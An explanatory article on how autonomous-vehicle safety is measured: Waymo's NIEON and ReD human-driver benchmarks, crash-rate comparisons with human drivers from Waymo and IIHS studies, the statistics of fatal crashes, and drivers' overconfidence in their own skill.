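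In July 2026, the Trump administration was still drafting requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Meanwhile, American companies have chosen their own human benchmarks, and Waymo has published a fairly detailed explanation of its choice.

### NIEON, Waymo's always-attentive driver

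Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") represents a driver who is sober and awake and watches the danger throughout an emergency. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives like this all the time.

The model starts from what the driver expects. Someone following another car normally expects it to carry on at about the same speed. If that car brakes hard, the surprise begins when its movement starts to contradict the expectation, and the model times the response from that moment. The surprise is complete when the evidence clearly favours a different explanation, that the car is making an emergency stop. Waymo's analysts mark both moments by hand, using a library of scenarios that defines the expectation and the surprise in each.

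The time between the two moments determines how long the modelled driver takes to respond, so it reacts quickly to a sudden surprise and more slowly to a danger that develops gradually. Waymo's researchers fitted a statistical model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road, and NIEON uses a single estimate from that model for each situation.

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* argues that older methods predict that people will respond later than they really do in sudden emergencies and earlier in ones that develop slowly. If so, a model driver with a fixed reaction time, like the one in Regulation 157, is too easy for software to beat when a car swerves without warning and too hard to beat when a car edges out of a side road.

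After the response time, the modelled driver brakes, steers or does both. Braking increases at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which takes a little under 0.3 seconds. This driver brakes slightly harder than the one in Regulation 157 and reaches full braking in about half the time.

In a swerve, the simulated driver aims for a point four metres to one side of the original path. The point's distance ahead is two metres plus the distance the car travels in one second, or about 15 metres at 30 mph. The model limits how sharply the car can turn and how fast the driver can spin the steering wheel. Each simulation covers braking in a straight line and while swerving left or right, and discards any swerve that would take the car off the road or into a fixed object.

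### Sixteen emergencies in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON and Waymo's system on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know why Waymo wanted the work, reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes from police reports, photographs and vehicle data. The researchers removed cases that Waymo's system could not have encountered, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. In the remaining 72 crashes, they could put the software in the place of one driver or the other, which gave them 91 simulations.

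In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action, such as failing to give way, had led to the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes simply by not doing the same thing. This is a real benefit of automation but a poor test of skill, since most attentive drivers would not have acted that way either.

In the other 39 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had to respond. In three, another vehicle hit the car from behind and nothing the software did could have helped. In 20, the software avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car inching out. The remaining 16 required hard braking or steering, and the researchers ran these again with NIEON taking over when the emergency began.

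Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. Across the 16, the system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% compared with the original crashes, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Both avoided all seven collisions involving pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic. The other nine collisions were at intersections, where the system prevented five and NIEON prevented three.

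The six collisions that the NIEON driver model failed to prevent all involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. In each one, Waymo's system either avoided the crash or had a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact.

A margin of two collisions in 16 is too small to show how much safer the system would be across a city. The injury figures are more persuasive because Waymo's system did better in every case where the outcomes differed. This makes sense because software that monitors all directions should react sooner than a person to a car turning across its path. Waymo simulated its own software, although it assumed longer processing delays than normal.

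Waymo released the study by Scanlon and colleagues in 2022, but SAE International, the engineering standards body, did not publish it until April 2026. The results therefore describe the software of four years earlier.

### Reaction without judgement

NIEON takes control only once an emergency has begun. Until then, the simulated car follows the speed and path that Waymo's system chose. The comparison therefore tests the attention and reaction involved in collision avoidance, but not the judgement involved in conflict avoidance.

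In one of the Chandler cases, this made the modelled driver's collision slightly more likely to cause serious injury than the real one. The real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned across the road. NIEON approached at the limit because Waymo's system did, and it could not slow down enough to make up the difference.

Waymo's system also avoided more crashes through judgement than through reaction. Excluding the three cars hit from behind, 36 crashes were avoidable. The system avoided 20 through early, gentle action and 12 through emergency manoeuvres. The study automatically credited NIEON with avoiding the same 20. The study therefore shows that Waymo's system anticipated trouble better than the drivers in the original crashes, many of whom were impaired, but it does not show whether the system did so as well as a careful and competent driver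 would.

A calculation of stopping distances shows how much this can matter. If a car travels at speed *v*, the driver reacts after time *t* and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate *a*, then:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Take a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 7.6 m/s², which are the values in Regulation 157 without the extra time for judging the risk and building up the braking:

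| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 5.7 m | 3.8 m | 9.5 m |
| 10 mph | 3.4 m | 1.3 m | 4.7 m |

If a child steps out from behind a parked van six metres ahead, driving at 10 mph instead of 17 mph helps more than excellent reflexes. At 10 mph, the driver stops with more than a metre to spare. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car in Santa Monica before it braked, the driver has barely begun to brake when the car hits the child at about 16 mph. To stop in time from 17 mph, the driver would have to react in under 0.3 seconds, faster than people normally do in traffic.

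A NIEON test of this scene would start both the software and the modelled driver at the speed the software had chosen. If that was 17 mph, the software could outperform the model by reacting first and hitting the child at a lower speed. The result would not show that a careful driver might have been doing 10 mph. If the company then reprogrammed its cars to pass parked vans at 25 mph, the modelled driver would also start at 25 mph, and the software might still outperform it.

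Scanlon and colleagues describe NIEON as a benchmark for collision avoidance only, and say that evaluating conflict avoidance would take an additional reference model. Such a model would be much harder to build. Researchers can measure reaction times from recordings of near-crashes, but they have no similar way to measure how fast a driver *should* pass a row of parked cars. Slowing to 10 mph is prudent outside a school when children are leaving, but causes needless delay on an empty road at midnight. Careful people may reasonably disagree about how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety.

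### ReD, the successor model

Waymo's newer model, ReD (short for Reference Driver), simulates more of what a driver does in an emergency. Schumann, Engström and colleagues described it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026). Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its own system avoids crashes.

NIEON gives the modelled driver a response time and a preset manoeuvre, which the driver carries out from start to finish. ReD's driver can choose between manoeuvres and change plans partway through. ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats behaviour as an attempt to avoid surprising and unwelcome outcomes. For a driver, these include collisions, harsh braking and leaving the lane.

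ReD's driver judges the distance and speed of a car ahead from how large it looks and how quickly its image grows. The driver doesn't notice very slow growth, so it is late to see that a distant car is braking. The model then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it gives more weight to paths that obey the rules of the road, but it reduces that extra weight if the other vehicle starts to break the rules.

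Surprise builds up as the driver's current plan looks worse, and the driver looks for a new plan only when that surprise reaches a threshold. The driver considers a limited number of options, because people cannot compare hundreds of manoeuvres in half a second. In one simulation, the driver was following a car at 15 metres per second (34 mph) when the car ahead braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake pedal, a total of 1.4 seconds.

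Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three kinds of emergency. One was a car braking ahead, for which they used published analyses of how quickly and how hard people brake. The model reproduced the main patterns, including slower responses when the cars are farther apart.

In another test, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane. Volunteers in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds had faced the same situation at three angles, with responses from 21 or 22 people for each. Most volunteers found a way past the car when it crossed at a steep or shallow angle, but most crashed when it came at a medium angle, straight towards them. The model also crashed in 82% of its simulations at the medium angle.

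The researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to match human behaviour in those two situations, so a good match there partly reflects that tuning. They then used the same settings for a third situation, in which a car turned right at a red light into the driver's path. In a Canadian simulator study, most people had avoided the car if it waited at the line before pulling out, but drivers often crashed if it never stopped. The model did much the same, and its typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This test is the best evidence for ReD because the researchers had not tuned the model to these results, but it covers only one manoeuvre, in two versions, with 26 human responses to each.

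ReD is realistic partly because it copies human limitations. When the researchers let the modelled driver respond without waiting for surprise to build up, it avoided every collision with the car that failed to stop, unlike the people in the study. When they let it consider ten times as many plans in the medium-angle drift, its crash rate fell from 82% to 52%. A model of human behaviour should include these limitations, but they complicate ReD's use as a safety standard. If the modelled driver usually crashes in some situation, a self-driving car could usually crash there too and still match the benchmark.

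Waymo describes ReD as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark", but the paper only presents a model of human drivers matched to the usual responses of simulator volunteers. About 10% of those volunteers crashed without any noticeable reaction in the hardest version of the red-light test. The model leaves out this kind of distraction, so "attentive driver" describes it well. Whether the modeled driver is also careful and competent in the legal sense depends on anticipation.

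Waymo says that ReD can model proactive avoidance, in which a competent driver foresees a risk and avoids it. This claim has some basis, since ReD was developed from an earlier model of routine driving that dealt with blocked views, and its simulated driver favours actions that reveal more about what is ahead. But all three comparisons with human behaviour begin with another vehicle creating an emergency. In those situations, switching off the model's information-seeking component made almost no difference to the outcome.

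Schumann and colleagues say the model needs further work on road users hidden behind objects. They say it also needs better ways to represent how drivers detect movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street. A child running out from behind a parked van involves both problems, so the paper does not show that ReD's driver would approach the van at the speed a careful person would choose.

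### Who builds the benchmark

The Chandler study had four authors, all from Waymo. The ReD paper had seven, four from Waymo and three from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Waymo therefore helped build both of the models of human drivers against which it tests its own system.

Small choices in such a model can decide the result. At 17 mph, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds about 0.8 metres to the stopping distance, which may turn a near miss into a collision. There is no sign that Waymo slowed its modelled drivers to make its software look better, and NIEON brakes harder than the driver in the UN regulation. Waymo has also released ReD's research code under a licence that permits non-commercial use, including benchmarking in research publications, so outsiders can test its assumptions.

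Few alternatives are both independent of the industry and thoroughly tested. The models in Regulation 157 belong to regulators, but they cover only three kinds of event on motorways. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, gives mathematical rules for staying out of situations where a crash becomes unavoidable. These rules address conflict avoidance, but they set limits for a car to respect and do not predict what a careful person would do.

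BMW's Stochastic Cognitive Model is openly available, but Schumann and colleagues found that its published tests covered only a few cases of collision avoidance. They judged the tests of driveBOT, a commercial model from cogniBIT, more comprehensive, but they had too little information about how it works to compare it properly. They also tried ADAPT, which learns to predict traffic from large amounts of driving data. It matched human drivers poorly when an oncoming car drifted into the lane, probably because such emergencies are rare in the data.

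The behavioural tests that British and Dutch authorities are developing are more independent of manufacturers, and they let an examiner observe anticipation directly, such as whether a car slows near a school before any child appears. But staging hundreds of emergencies on public roads would be unsafe, so a simulator is better suited to testing those. The proposed UN guidance would let a manufacturer combine the two methods. Examiners could judge how fast a car passes the parked van, and its braking when the child runs out could be compared with that of a reference model.

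## What the crash record shows against each human benchmark

Reference models show how self-driving software handles emergencies that engineers have selected, while crash records cover whatever the cars met on the road. But crash records usually allow a comparison only with the average human driver, so any conclusion about attentive drivers requires some inference.

Waymo has by far the largest published record. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Three months earlier, the total was just over 220 million miles and the reduction was 94% (Waymo, 2026).

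The table compares Waymo's crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo publishes the reductions, and the approximate counts and 95% confidence intervals are calculated from them.

| Outcome | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
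| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo car. The reduction varies much more by type of crash. For crashes with any reported injury, the main types are:

| Type of crash | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
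| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions account for almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them the Waymo is probably the car in front. In an earlier sample of two-vehicle rear-end collisions, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit another vehicle twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Attentive human drivers also get hit from behind, so Waymo's advantage over them is likely to be smallest in this type of crash.

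Waymo's methods come from studies by its own researchers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The largest, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Waymo's summary gives reductions of 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% for those that injured cyclists. The 85% reduction in crashes with serious injuries was much less certain because it rested on only two such crashes, according to The Verge. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 98%. The latest release has a much narrower interval because it includes only one more such crash over almost five times the distance.

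### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little. Crash rates vary within a county, so it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

The fair human benchmark for a robotaxi fleet is the number of vehicles in crashes per mile, rather than the number of crashes. A Waymo hit by a human driver counts as one vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers should count as two. Across the United States in 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles.

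Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, while robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that cause injuries. Waymo therefore adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward by nearly half. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national average that may not suit every city, but the reduction is large with or without it. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where the reductions are just as large or larger.

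Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched. A robotaxi that stops suddenly and makes two other cars collide therefore doesn't count as having crashed.

Waymo includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the benchmark because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but says nobody has good local estimates of how many miles people drive while impaired.

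### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This avoided having to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. They didn't count damage to an expensive sensor as a reason to report. After excluding incidents such as those in car parks or under manual control, they judged 159 of the remaining 736 crashes certainly or possibly serious enough to report.

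Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same four urban areas. That is a 68% reduction (confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes with a known non-fatal injury, the reduction was 81% (confidence interval 68% to 89%). The injury reduction is very close to Waymo's own figure, although the researchers used a different method.

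The results vary more by city. In San Francisco, the institute found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo had 25 crashes there, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 58% for the reduction. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes and means little.

The disagreement over San Francisco is partly about how dangerous its human drivers are. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues found about 1.3 in both places. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense city streets where its cars work. Waymo's method matches its driving more closely, but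 it makes the result depend on a more complicated adjustment.

The institute's sample was too small to confirm every kind of improvement. Waymo's cars were in three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but the confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's 86% reduction in cyclist injuries is better evidence because it comes from more than five times the mileage.

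### Slower streets and empty cars

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, says that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. The institute's data support this, with nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happening on roads with a limit of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Crashes are less severe on slower roads, and a benchmark that covers a whole urban area doesn't fully account for that.

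Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow. Human drivers there rarely drive in snow either, so the comparison is fair for those cities, but someone who commutes on a fast rural road in Minnesota can't learn much from it.

About 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones, which may mean that its cars do more of their driving at night. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this difference may make Waymo look worse in the comparison. Waymo can't adjust for it because the human mileage data don't include the time of day.

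Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 reportable crashes, and 81% of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the car was occupied. If the empty cars had carried people and injuries had been as common as in the occupied ones, the institute's 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74%, which is still a large improvement. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes is also reassuring, because airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the Waymo.

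Pooling several years of mileage assumes that the software stays about equally safe. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because new software might be much worse. Strictly applying this rule would leave every company with too little mileage to prove anything. A reasonable compromise is to keep the long record but also check recent months separately, which becomes easier as the fleet grows.

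### Ride-hail drivers, insurance claims and newer cars

In 2023, Cruise used human ride-hail drivers as its benchmark. They do the same work as robotaxis, on similar streets and at similar hours, but they aren't necessarily attentive, since they work long shifts and take directions from a phone. Waymo says no public source of crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers covers a wide range of outcomes, so outsiders can't check a comparison with these drivers the way they can check one based on police records.

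Insurance claims come a little closer to measuring how well somebody drives. People file liability claims when they blame the insured driver, so a car hit from behind while waiting at a light usually won't face one. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims.

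A later study by the same group covered 25.3 million miles and added a stricter benchmark, human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021:

| Type of claim | Fewer than all human drivers | Fewer than drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Injury | 92% | 90% |

These results imply that drivers of newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Some of that difference is due to safety equipment such as automatic braking, and some may be due to who buys new cars. The stricter benchmark hardly changes Waymo's result. But some drivers of newer cars also drive drunk or look at their phones, so it still doesn't compare Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers.

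### Would Waymo also beat attentive drivers?

Since nobody has measured how often attentive drivers crash on Waymo's streets, the answer has to be an inference from the mixture formula, in which *p* is the share of miles that people drive while impaired or distracted and *k* is how many times as dangerous those miles are. If a self-driving car has a proportion *R* fewer crashes than average, then:

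risk compared with an attentive driver = (1 − *R*) × (1 + *p*(*k* − 1))

The car is safer than an attentive driver when this ratio is below 1, which happens when *p*(*k* − 1) is less than *R* / (1 − *R*). The last two columns of the table show how dangerous bad driving would have to be for an attentive driver to be as safe as the car, if bad driving makes up 10% or 50% of miles.

| Result | Reduction | Limit on *p*(*k* − 1) | *k* if *p* is 10% | *k* if *p* is 50% |
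|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 95% | 19 | 191 | 39 |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 82% | 4.6 | 47 | 10 |
| Police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 68% | 2.1 | 22 | 5.3 |
| Injury in a rear-end crash (Waymo) | 48% | 0.9 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Police-reportable crashes in San Francisco (Teoh and colleagues) | 35% | 0.5 | 6.4 | 2.1 |

By Goodall's figures, average driving is about 1.5 times as risky as model driving, so *p*(*k* − 1) is about 0.5. Waymo's 68% reduction leaves 32% of the average crash rate, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives 48%, so Waymo would have about half as many reportable crashes as sober, attentive and cautious humans. The San Francisco result is only just better than this benchmark, and its confidence interval is so wide that Waymo could easily be worse than an attentive driver there on that measure.

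This assumes the ratio of 1.5 also holds for crashes serious enough to report. The true ratio for those crashes may be higher, but only a ratio above 3 would reverse the conclusion.

For the most severe crashes, Waymo can be compared with attentive drivers without estimating *k*. The reduction needed to match attentive drivers can't be larger than the share of crashes that happen during bad driving. Drunk or speeding drivers were 32% of car and light truck drivers in fatal crashes in 2024. Adding the high estimates of 29% for distraction and 21% for drowsiness, as if no driver were in two of these groups, gives 82%. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is larger than that, and so is the lower end of its confidence interval, 85%. The percentages count slightly different things and describe deaths more than serious injuries, but it is hard to find a plausible assumption under which attentive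 drivers would do as well.

Waymo is harder to compare with the best drivers, because nobody has measured their crash rate directly. The lowest rate in Goodall's figures is for people driving with a child in the rear seat, who crashed 67% less often than average. Waymo's 68% reduction is practically the same. Its reductions of 82% for injuries and 95% for serious injuries are larger, but these drivers may also avoid a larger share of severe crashes than of minor ones. So the evidence is fairly strong that Waymo beats attentive drivers, but only suggestive that it beats the best ones.

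### Why deaths are harder to settle

Kalra did the 2016 calculation with Susan Paddock, a statistician at RAND. In their abstract, which the security technologist Schneier reproduces in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, they estimated that some comparisons could require up to hundreds of billions of miles of driving. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

If deaths happen at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers requires this chance to be no more than 5% when *r* is the human rate, so *n* must be at least about 3/*r*. At the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 272 million miles without a death.

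Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. Zipper reports two in their first 127 million miles or so, a seven-car collision in San Francisco and a crash in Tempe, Arizona. Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Under the same calculation, two deaths raise the distance required from 272 million miles to about 570 million. A fleet with only a small advantage would also have to drive much farther to show that it is safer, around 5 billion miles if it had 20% fewer deaths than average.

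Waymo's fatal crash rate is not directly comparable to the national death rate, although Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared them when he told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is worse than the average American driver's rate of about one death every 80 million miles. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. As with crashes in general, the fair comparison is the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per mile driven.

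In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers in four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over the 127 million miles in which Waymo's cars were in two. That difference is far too small to show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers have the lower rate of fatal crashes.

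Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its count of serious crashes includes them. That count is three, so it includes at most three fatal crashes. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, they would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. If all three serious crashes were fatal, the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from a tenth of the human rate to one and a half times it.

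The human rate covers whole urban areas, including faster roads where crashes are more often fatal, so the comparison favors Waymo. Waymo also can't classify a serious crash until it obtains the police report, so the count may rise later.

Waymo's cars have been in three fatal crashes. If they are in no more, Waymo would need about 350 million miles to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than the average human driver's in those cities. It drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so it could pass that distance around the end of the year. Removing drunk drivers would lower the human benchmark by roughly a fifth, and Waymo would then need about 440 million miles to show that it beats it. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take 2 billion miles, which allows for more crashes along the way and a firmer answer.

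Until then, the best evidence on deaths is indirect. Serious injuries and deaths often come from the same kinds of crash, such as high-speed collisions at intersections. Waymo's cars have had very few serious crashes of any kind, so a lower death rate is likely. But software could have a rare fault that kills people without first causing many injuries, and only more mileage can rule that out.

### Other companies' records

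IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives crash rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. American rules require companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported 53 crashes in the institute's sample, ten of them possibly serious enough to involve the police. Without Zoox's mileage, it is impossible to tell whether that record is good or bad.

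Cruise's crashes looked somewhat worse than Waymo's. About 35% were possibly police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. In crashes involving driverless cars, the researchers thought the driverless car was or might have been the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's cases and 16% of Waymo's. These shares don't show that Cruise crashed more often, and the two fleets drove in different places. Still, the differences show why one robotaxi company's safety record can't be used as evidence of another's safety. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit.

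Tesla's early figures are bad but hard to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), its robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between their launch in the summer of 2025 and January 2026, nearly four times the human rate. A second Fortune article (2026) reported that they had driven about 800,000 miles and also gave an estimate of eight times the human rate. The lower estimate assumes that a human driver crashes about every 200,000 miles, and the higher one assumes every 500,000.

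Several of Tesla's crashes were also very minor. Of the five most recent, two involved backing into an object at 1 or 2 mph, which most drivers would never report, and a third was a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla. If only a fifth of the 14 were serious enough to report, as in the institute's sample of other companies, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, compared with the 1.6 to four expected from the two benchmarks. NHTSA has since raised its reporting threshold, so the true share may be higher. These figures don't suggest that Tesla is close to Waymo's record, but 800,000 miles is too little driving to support a precise multiple.

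By August 2026 Tesla had reported 35 robotaxi crashes in Texas, according to the law firm Reyes Law. In five of them, Tesla says, a remote worker was driving or recovering the car when it crashed. Those five count against the service's safety record, but they are weak evidence of how well the automated system drives. Tesla has also used confidentiality rules to withhold descriptions of its crashes, which leaves outsiders with less detail.

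### The figure of 9.1 crashes per million miles

People still repeat the claim that self-driving cars have 9.1 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 4.1, sometimes adding that the self-driving cars cause far fewer injuries. These numbers date back at least to Schoettle and Sivak's *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015), though they can be mistaken for a recent result that contradicts Waymo's.

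Schoettle and Sivak, at the University of Michigan, counted 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles of testing between 2012 and September 2015. All 11 involved cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, with test drivers on board. For human drivers, they raised the national rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles to 4.1 to allow for unreported crashes.

The comparison was weak even then. The confidence intervals overlapped, at 4.5 to 16.3 crashes per million miles for the self-driving cars and 3.5 to 4.7 for human drivers. The other driver was at fault in all 11 crashes involving self-driving cars. Eight of those crashes happened while the self-driving car was stopped or moving at no more than 5 mph, and eight were rear-end collisions.

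The claim about injuries misstates the original study. Schoettle and Sivak found *more* injuries per mile in self-driving cars, 3.29 per million miles versus 1.02 for human drivers after the same kind of correction. They found that the injuries were less severe, since all four people hurt had minor injuries. Those four injuries came from two crashes, so the rate was extremely uncertain.

Comparing only crashes of similar severity reversed the result. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd excluded Google's early crashes that were too minor for a police report, compared the rest with police-reported human crashes, and found that the self-driving cars' crash rate was 64% lower than that of human drivers.

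## How drivers judge whether a self-driving car is safer than they are

However good a self-driving car's crash record is, people decide whether to switch by what they believe about the car and about their own driving. On safety alone, a driver should switch when they expect a lower crash risk from the car than from driving themselves. But convenience may persuade them to accept a slightly more dangerous car, while a high price or a dislike of being driven by a machine may make them hold out for a safer one. Let *c* be the car's risk as the driver perceives it, *d* the driver's own perceived risk, and *m* the extra risk the driver would accept in return for the car's other advantages. The driver switches when:

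*c* < *d* + *m*

Suppose the average human driver's risk is 100 and one driver believes their own is 60. On safety alone, this driver should refuse a car with a risk of 90 and accept one with a risk of 50. If being able to read on the way to work is worth an extra risk of 35 to them (*m* = 35), they should accept the car at 90. If they hate giving up control so much that *m* is −20, they will refuse even the car at 50.

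Overconfidence lowers *d*, distrust of the manufacturer's figures raises *c*, and dislike of machines lowers *m*. Each makes the driver demand a safer car, so researchers cannot tell which is responsible if they only ask drivers how safe the car must be.

### How much of the demand is reasonable

A driver who really is better than average has good reason to refuse a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Goodall estimates that people who are sober, rested, attentive and cautious have 33% fewer crashes than the average driver. Someone who always drove like that would increase their crash risk by about a third if they switched to a car only 10% safer than the average driver.

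Most drivers can be in this position at once. Suppose ten drivers cover the same distance, nine of them always attentive and one always impaired, and they crash at the invented rates used earlier, 1 per million miles for attentive driving and 11 for impaired driving. The average is then 2 crashes per million miles, so the nine attentive drivers are twice as safe as average. Only the impaired driver would be safer in the car described earlier, which was 25% safer than average.

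Most people think they crash less than average, and they may be right, because a few terrible drivers raise the average crash rate. To show that people overrate themselves, researchers have to ask them how they rank against other drivers, since only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, the one in the middle of the ranking.

### The better-than-average effect

Most people tend to rate themselves above average, a pattern called the better-than-average effect. The best-known evidence among drivers is a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, who asked 80 people in Sweden and 81 in the United States to rank their safety or skill against the other participants. In the Swedish group, 77% thought they were safer than the median driver and 69% thought they were more skilful. In the American group, 88% thought they were safer and 93% thought they were more skilful.

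Svenson's groups were small. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) was the first close replication with a large sample, 1,203 Americans. The researchers asked participants to compare themselves with other drivers in their state, and gave each participant one of three response scales to check whether the format was producing the effect. On both scales that asked for a rank, more than 90% of people said they were safer than the median driver, and half put themselves in roughly the safest 30%.

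When the researchers added a midpoint labelled "average", the share of people who claimed above-median skill fell from 91% to 78%, which is still far more than half.

### Self-ratings and the safety people demand

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies testing whether people who think highly of their own driving also demand more safety from self-driving cars. The first used answers from 1,745 people in a nationally representative American sample. Half imagined that Uber and Lyft offered self-driving cars, and the other half imagined that the companies calculated a safety level for each human driver. All participants chose the smallest share of the average driver's crashes that the car or driver would have to avoid before they would accept a ride. They also estimated what share of all crashes would disappear if everybody drove like them.

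The median answer to the second question was 66%, and Goodall's drivers with a child in the rear seat beat the average by 67%. Half of the respondents were therefore claiming to drive at least about as safely as those drivers.

Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. This is close to the safety-only rule's prediction of about 7%, the share of people who rated themselves less than 10% safer than average. Even if all of those people accepted the car, at least a third of those who accepted it must have thought they drove more safely than it did. Convenience may have persuaded them, or they may have been comparing the car with another taxi instead of their own driving.

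The second study asked 896 Americans to rank how safely they drive compared with other drivers in the country. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them. Only 24% of drivers can rank that high, but half of the respondents placed themselves in that group, so at least half of those who did were wrong. According to Bonnefon, 5% of respondents gave themselves the top score of 100, meaning the best driver in the United States.

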